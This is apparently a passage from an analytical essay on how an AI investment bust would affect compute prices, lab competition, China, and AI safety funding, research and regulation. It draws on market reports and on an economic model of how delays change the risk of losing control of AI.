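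This gives the leading labs room to grow even if the world stops adding compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the world's total compute, so taking over all of it would increase their compute five- to sevenfold. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI's compute had grown about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. If both labs kept growing at OpenAI's pace, they would be using all of the world's compute in 14 to 16 months. They would reach half of it, which would itself be ambitious, in 8 to 10 months. Their share has probably grown since then, which leaves less room.

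Large amounts of compute can change hands quickly. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, an xAI data center with computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100s. That was as much as 30% of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025. SpaceX charged $1.25 billion a month for the site. It had struggled to connect the site to its other data centers, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). A bust could produce many more deals like this, at lower prices.

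Cloud companies would take most of the losses. OpenAI and Anthropic mainly rent their compute and can cut back on training and experiments at short notice, while a cloud company needs years of rent to recover the cost of a data center. Smaller clouds are especially exposed because their lenders depend on hyperscalers to guarantee the loans. SemiAnalysis' *How to Price a GPU Loan* warns that under the current financing model, lending would stop once hyperscalers could not guarantee any more loans.

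How much labs gained from cheaper compute would depend on their contracts. Anthropic is due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, but after early 2027 the agreement can end on 90 days' notice, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026), a Chinese news report. That would let Anthropic bargain for lower rents or leave. However, MacCarthy cites a Reuters report that Anthropic expects to spend at least $518 billion over the coming decade, largely through deals it cannot cancel. A lab locked into old prices would have to keep paying them while its competitors paid less.

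### Why cheap compute helps only once

Suppose a lab rents all its compute at the current market price. If a bust halves its budget and rental prices fall 60%, the lab can rent 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 times as much compute as before.

But the lab's compute had been growing fourfold a year. At that pace, a 1.25-fold increase takes about two months, so after a year the lab would be about ten months behind its old pace. If rents had not fallen, it would have half its old compute and be 18 months behind, so cheaper compute would save it about eight months. To keep its old pace for the year on half the budget, the lab would need rents to fall 87.5%, slightly more than the price of IDT's phone line fell in two years.

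The next year is harder for the lab because rents do not fall 60% again. The table assumes that the lab's budget stays at half its old level and that compute gets about 30% more cost-effective each year after the initial fall. That is the historical rate for AI chips, according to Epoch AI.

| | Budget | Rent per unit of compute | Compute the lab can rent | Compute at the old growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
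| Before the bust | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| After one year | 50 | 40 | 1.25 | 4 |
| After two years | 50 | 31 | 1.6 | 16 |
| After three years | 50 | 24 | 2.1 | 64 |

The lab would have to triple its budget every year to return to fourfold growth. The table may also overstate how much compute the lab could afford, since its figures depend on the surplus lasting. If cloud companies stopped replacing old chips, the surplus would shrink and rents would recover. If rents returned to their normal trend by the third year, the lab could afford only 1.1 times its original compute.

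The example also leaves out fixed contracts. A lab that had committed half its old budget to them would have to spend all its remaining money on compute at the old prices, leaving it with half its former compute and no money to buy more at the lower prices.

### Which labs would come out ahead

Google is in the best position to buy assets in a bust. It owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and its advertising business brings in money whatever happens to AI. It could take over failed rivals' half-finished sites and hire their researchers for less than during the boom. Meta could also keep spending through a bust, since Mark Zuckerberg controls the company and does not need other shareholders' approval.

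Even the richest companies have less money to spare than they used to. Epoch AI notes that capital spending now takes up most of the hyperscalers' operating profits. In a bust they could cancel some of their own construction and buy distressed sites instead, but their shareholders might not want them to spend the money on either.

OpenAI looks more vulnerable. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about as much as its annualized revenue in November, so it needs investors to pay for almost everything else. Anthropic also relies on outside money, but the $81.3 billion from its share sale could let it buy cheap compute in a short bust.

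Consolidation would give the surviving lab another one-time gain in compute. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind used slightly less than half of Google's roughly 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while OpenAI had about 1.7 million. Combining the two would have nearly doubled DeepMind's compute, equivalent to about half a year of growth at fourfold a year. The industry's total compute would not change, but the leading lab could train a larger model.

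Newcomers would probably gain less from cheap chips than they did from cheap fiber after the dot-com crash. Kshirsagar argues that a glut of "three-year-old chips at firesale prices" would not let them challenge tech giants that can afford the latest hardware. Old chips could help universities and startups test new ideas, and the company with the most compute won't necessarily be the one that finds a better algorithm. But a small company with a breakthrough would still need a large cluster to make full use of it.

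### Whether China would benefit

Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could gain from an American bust. US companies short of money might raise prices and turn to military contracts, leaving much of the world to cheaper Chinese models. Countries that built those models into their public services and industries would find it costly to switch. China's AI companies also receive state investment and subsidies, which would protect them from nervous investors. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute similarly argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that China is less exposed because it concentrates on using AI in areas such as manufacturing and logistics.

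Parts of this argument are outdated. Chatham House said language models were hitting a plateau, but progress has sped up since. A bust that left surplus compute would also make models cheaper to run, so American companies would have less need to raise prices. Private investors as well as the state fund Chinese AI, so a global loss of confidence would hurt it too.

China's shortage of compute is a bigger problem for the argument. Chinese companies have relied partly on smuggled chips and on renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers. According to Michael Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026), the US is now restricting those rentals, which could free up capacity for American labs. If the restrictions held during a bust, most of the surplus would be available to American labs but not Chinese ones.

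However, a glut might increase pressure to loosen export controls. In December 2025 President Trump said the US would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved Chinese customers. Companies with H200s they could not rent out would have a strong reason to lobby for more such sales. Chatham House thinks a bust could instead prompt Washington to tighten the controls to protect its lead.

Chatham House is more convincing that Chinese models would gain customers than that Chinese labs would catch up at the frontier. Many Chinese models are open, so anyone can download and run them, and cloud companies outside China could offer them cheaply on surplus American chips. Chinese models could then spread even if Chinese labs gained no compute. To catch up at the frontier, those labs would need their own chip supply to keep growing while American labs' supply stayed flat.

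## What a bust would do to AI safety funding, research and regulation

A bust that delayed AI by a year or two would give safety researchers more time, but it could also cut their funding, because much of the field depends on donors who made their fortunes in AI and other technology companies.

### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Benjamin Todd raised this problem in 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, still seemed to own shares in Meta, and other safety donors had stakes in Anthropic. AI shares would probably crash alongside other shares and cryptocurrencies, so donors' wealth could halve.

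Todd compared this to the crypto crash of 2022, when the exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a leading backer of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and funds much AI safety work. Todd thought an AI crash would probably tighten funding less than it tightened in 2023, but that the damage could spread as canceled projects hurt morale, leading to infighting and then hostile press. The comparison is loose, because Bankman-Fried's fortune rested on fraud and vanished within days, while shares that fall by half still have value and may recover.

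### Mission hedging

Some donors own AI shares as a form of mission hedging, which means holding assets that gain value when the problem they want to fight gets worse.

Suppose a donor with $100 million is choosing between cash and AI shares, and that a bust and rapid AI progress are equally likely. The shares would fall to $50 million in a bust and rise to $150 million if AI advances quickly. Suppose also that $1 million does one unit of good in a bust but two units when AI is advancing quickly, because the danger is closer.

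| Holding | Value if AI advances quickly | Value in a bust | Average good done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | $100 million | $100 million | 150 units |
| AI shares | $150 million | $50 million | 175 units |

The shares do about 17% more good than the cash, even though both holdings are worth $100 million on average. But if money does twice as much good in a bust, the shares do only 125 units of good while cash still does 150. A reader of Todd's post suggested that if rapid progress would almost certainly end badly, donors should prepare for the future in which a crash gives them more time, and hold assets that do well in it.

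The hedge also fails if share prices stop rising as AI becomes more dangerous. A donor who had hedged with Nvidia shares would have lost almost half the money between October 6 and November 20, 2026, based on figures in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026), even though AI progress had sped up.

Critics also see a conflict of interest. One compared safety donors who own AI companies to climate donors who own oil companies, and argued that people waiting for their Anthropic shares to soar have a reason not to support a pause in AI development. Donors can put the shares in a charitable fund so that they don't profit personally, but they may still want the fund to grow.

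Todd shared this worry but thought selling would cost too much. If AI transformed the economy, AI companies might go from 5% of the stock market's value to more than 50%. Their shares would then have grown at least ten times as much as the market, so a donor with an index fund would miss 90% of the possible gains. Selling would not fully protect donors from a crash either, since their other investments would probably fall too.

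Todd's reply explains why donors might accept the conflict of interest, but the conflict remains. *ea as a moloch nobody chose* describes a newer version of the problem, in which wealthy AI employees fund the organizations that evaluate and oversee AI companies.

### After Anthropic's stock market debut

The sums are now much larger. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). The company also matches employees' share donations with its own shares. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested in Anthropic early, moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025.

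Much of this money could pass through Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Moskovitz and Tuna founded as Open Philanthropy. It has directed more than $8 billion to all its causes since 2014. It now has separate funds that other donors can join, including one for AI safety, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

The sell-off has not shrunk these fortunes so far. Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 offer price on November 24, according to *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (Dina, 2026). But they touched $124.17 on December 4, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (每日经济新闻, 2026). At that price the founders' pledge was worth about $168 billion, over $55 billion more than ten days earlier.

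Safety funding now depends heavily on Anthropic, so trouble at that one company could hurt it even during a boom. Todd had expected donors' wealth to rise and fall with AI shares in general, but on December 4 Anthropic closed 4% higher while Nvidia fell almost 8% and CoreWeave 12%, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower* (Deutscher, 2026).

Most of the new wealth also exists only on paper. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so a bust this winter would reduce the value of those shares before they could do either. Some of the money will go to global health and animal welfare. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few tech executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

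Still, if Anthropic's shares fell 90% from their December 4 high, the founders' pledge would be worth about $17 billion, twice what Coefficient Giving has directed since 2014. If the founders keep their pledge, a bust would more likely disappoint organizations that expanded because they expected a windfall than push total safety funding below its recent level.

### Safety work inside the labs

Labs also fund safety research themselves, and a bust would put more direct pressure on that work. Safety research uses chips that could be serving paying customers. A lab short of cash would probably protect its revenue first and cut research of every kind. It would have reason to keep some safety work, since businesses want models that behave reliably, but research on the dangers of future models brings in little money.

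The best-known disputes over safety at the labs come from boom years. In 2024 OpenAI closed its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Huamani, 2026). Safety work can evidently lose out even when money is plentiful. But these cases are a poor guide to what labs would do if money ran short, because the competition that can strain safety work in a boom might ease in a bust.

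On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could drive at 200 miles an hour but chooses something like 90, and spends the surplus on building its models the right way. A bust would shrink that surplus and might make shareholders less willing to let the company spend it on safety.

OpenAI may be the first real test of whether AI companies cut safety work when money is short. It has missed its revenue target and, according to reports that Deutscher cites, lowered the goal for its current funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion. If it cut its safety staff or their compute in the coming months, that would be better evidence than anything that happened during the boom.

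### Whether a crash would help or hurt regulation

Todd expected a crash to set back AI regulation. People who had warned about AI could look like alarmists who had fallen for another bubble. New rules might become harder to pass for some years because the problem would seem less urgent. Todd did not think this reaction would be rational and said a 50% fall in AI shares would barely change how much effort AI safety deserves.

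Remmelt Ellen, who campaigns for restrictions on AI companies, argued in *We're not prepared for an AI market crash* that campaigners could briefly use a crash to win enforceable limits on compute and data scraping, protections for workers, and liability for harmful products. Labs would be short of money and their executives distracted, while journalists turned against them and the public grew angry about the waste. Ellen thought this was a better opportunity than waiting for an AI accident to alarm governments, since by then people might have died and the models would already be dangerous.

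Ellen and Todd agree that a crash would discredit warnings about very powerful AI. Ellen even expects rules aimed at artificial general intelligence to become harder to pass, but is counting on people with other complaints, such as artists, privacy advocates, environmentalists and families targeted by deepfakes. It is unclear whether their anger would produce limits that also reduce the larger dangers. A cap on compute would probably slow the development of the most capable models, while a ban on some kinds of data scraping might do little.

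Readers doubted that a crash would weaken the labs as much as Ellen hoped. One argued that cheap compute would help the labs withstand it, and Ellen agreed that this was a solid point. Another thought that only investors would be outraged, and that larger companies would buy the labs that failed. Ellen also acknowledged that an economy-wide crash would make it harder to pay campaigners.

In 2025 Ellen offered a $25,000 bet that the AI market would crash within a year, at odds of 1 to 7. Ellen roughly guessed the chance was 40%, far above the 12.5% needed to break even. Ellen defined a crash as a broad fall in investment in AI companies or in customer spending on them. Neither fell, and big tech companies' investment and Anthropic's revenue both kept rising steeply, so anyone who took the other side would have won. That counts against Ellen's timing, but it isn't evidence about how politics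 would change after a crash.

### The 2026 elections

Events in the fall of 2026 seem to fit Ellen's view better than Todd's, because support for regulation did not fall when AI shares did. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and utility bills that voters blamed on data centers, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) found that groups favoring AI safety did well and the industry's campaign groups did poorly. It judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it.

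But the worst falls came after the vote, so it is hard to credit the sell-off with the election result. The result may also have contributed to the fall in AI shares. Transformer also concluded that AI decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures.

The sell-off also did not create the conditions that either Todd or Ellen described. Anthropic raised a record sum in the middle of it, so the leading labs were not all weak. Models were improving quickly, so warnings about powerful AI did not look like hype. It would be a fairer test of Todd's prediction if investment fell for a year or more and progress visibly slowed. Testing Ellen's would require labs too short of money to lobby effectively.

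### What extra time is worth

The main argument for welcoming a slowdown is that safety research could catch up. Amodei has argued that slower progress could allow a year or two for testing, alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend) and interpretability (understanding what happens inside them).

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), by an economist at Texas A&M University, models what such time might be worth. It covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually all intellectual work. Following the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, Gan assumes that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of that chance are much lower, at 5% to 10%.

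In the model, each month of safety research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3% of the remaining danger, or about 64% over a year. If development stops for the first year and compute doesn't grow during it, the chance of losing control falls from 75% to 40%. Gan set the productivity of safety research to produce that 40%, so that figure is an assumption. But the same equations can estimate what would happen if a shortage of money also cut safety research during that year.

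| Safety research during a one-year delay | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| Usual share of compute | 40% |
| Half the usual share | 45% |
| No compute set aside for it | 57% |
| No progress at all | 76% |

Halving the compute for safety does fairly little harm here, because Gan assumes that half of safety progress needs no dedicated compute. For example, researchers can learn from models already in use. Losing the researchers could be much worse. If safety progress stopped entirely, the delay would slightly increase the danger, because people would spend an extra year exposed to the existing models.

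Gan's paper is about deliberate pauses, so applying it to a bust is an inference. The exact percentages matter less than the pattern. Extra time helps only if people are still doing safety research, so keeping researchers employed through a bust is a good use of donors' money.

### Why a bust differs from a pause

A pause can be followed by unusually fast progress if compute keeps growing in the meantime. In Gan's model, the speed of progress is

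dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^½

F is the capability of the lab's best model, K is the lab's compute, and x is the share of that compute used to improve capability. φ(F) reflects how much the lab's own models speed up research. Because of the square root, quadrupling the compute doubles the speed.

Compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so a lab that paused for a year would resume with four times the compute and work twice as fast as when it stopped. It would finish the 18 months of development in about 11 months, so the year's pause would delay completion by only about five months.

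A bust would slow the growth of compute itself. If compute stood still for a year while the lab kept using its existing chips, and then resumed its old growth, the lab would have no stock of unused compute to help it catch up. The table compares the two cases, and its last row applies Gan's equation to a bust.

| | Time to finish | Speed of progress at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 18 months | Normal |
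| One-year pause while compute grows | 23 months | 35% faster |
| One-year freeze in compute while research continues | 25 months | 25% slower |

It is not obvious whether slower progress after a bust would be safer. Gan finds that an early one-year pause would lower the chance of losing control by about five percentage points even if safety research achieved nothing, because the lab would spend less time with its most dangerous models. A bust would lengthen that time. But Gan assumes that doubling the speed of progress doesn't make each advance more dangerous. If people need time to understand each new model, the slower approach after a bust would be safer. Much of that advantage would disappear if investors rushed back or labs took over large numbers of idle chips.

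Growing compute also makes an agreement between rivals harder to maintain. In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the time a follower would need to catch up with the leader falls from 12 months to 5.7 after both sides have respected a pause for two years. If a bust slowed compute growth, such an agreement might be easier to keep than one made during a boom.

### If a different kind of AI follows

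Extra time would also help less if safety methods built for today's models did not work on later ones. Ellen worried that a crash would free researchers from the pressure to release products based on language models, and that with plenty of cheap compute they might invent designs that learn more from less data. Tools for reading a language model's reasoning might then be little use.

In Gan's model, a one-year pause at the start that moves compute from capability research to safety lowers the chance of losing control by about 60 percentage points if all the knowledge carries over to later models, or about 44 points if half of it becomes obsolete by the end. If safety research also becomes three times as productive as models improve, the best time to pause is about nine months in, when researchers can study models closer to the dangerous ones, but nobody can choose when a bust happens.

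A switch to a new kind of AI is most likely if the bust happens because language models have stopped improving. Language models were still improving quickly during the 2026 sell-off, so a bust resulting from it would probably leave most current safety methods relevant. If AI designs did change, safety work such as lab security and rules for testing dangerous systems would keep more of its usefulness than tools for inspecting one type of model.
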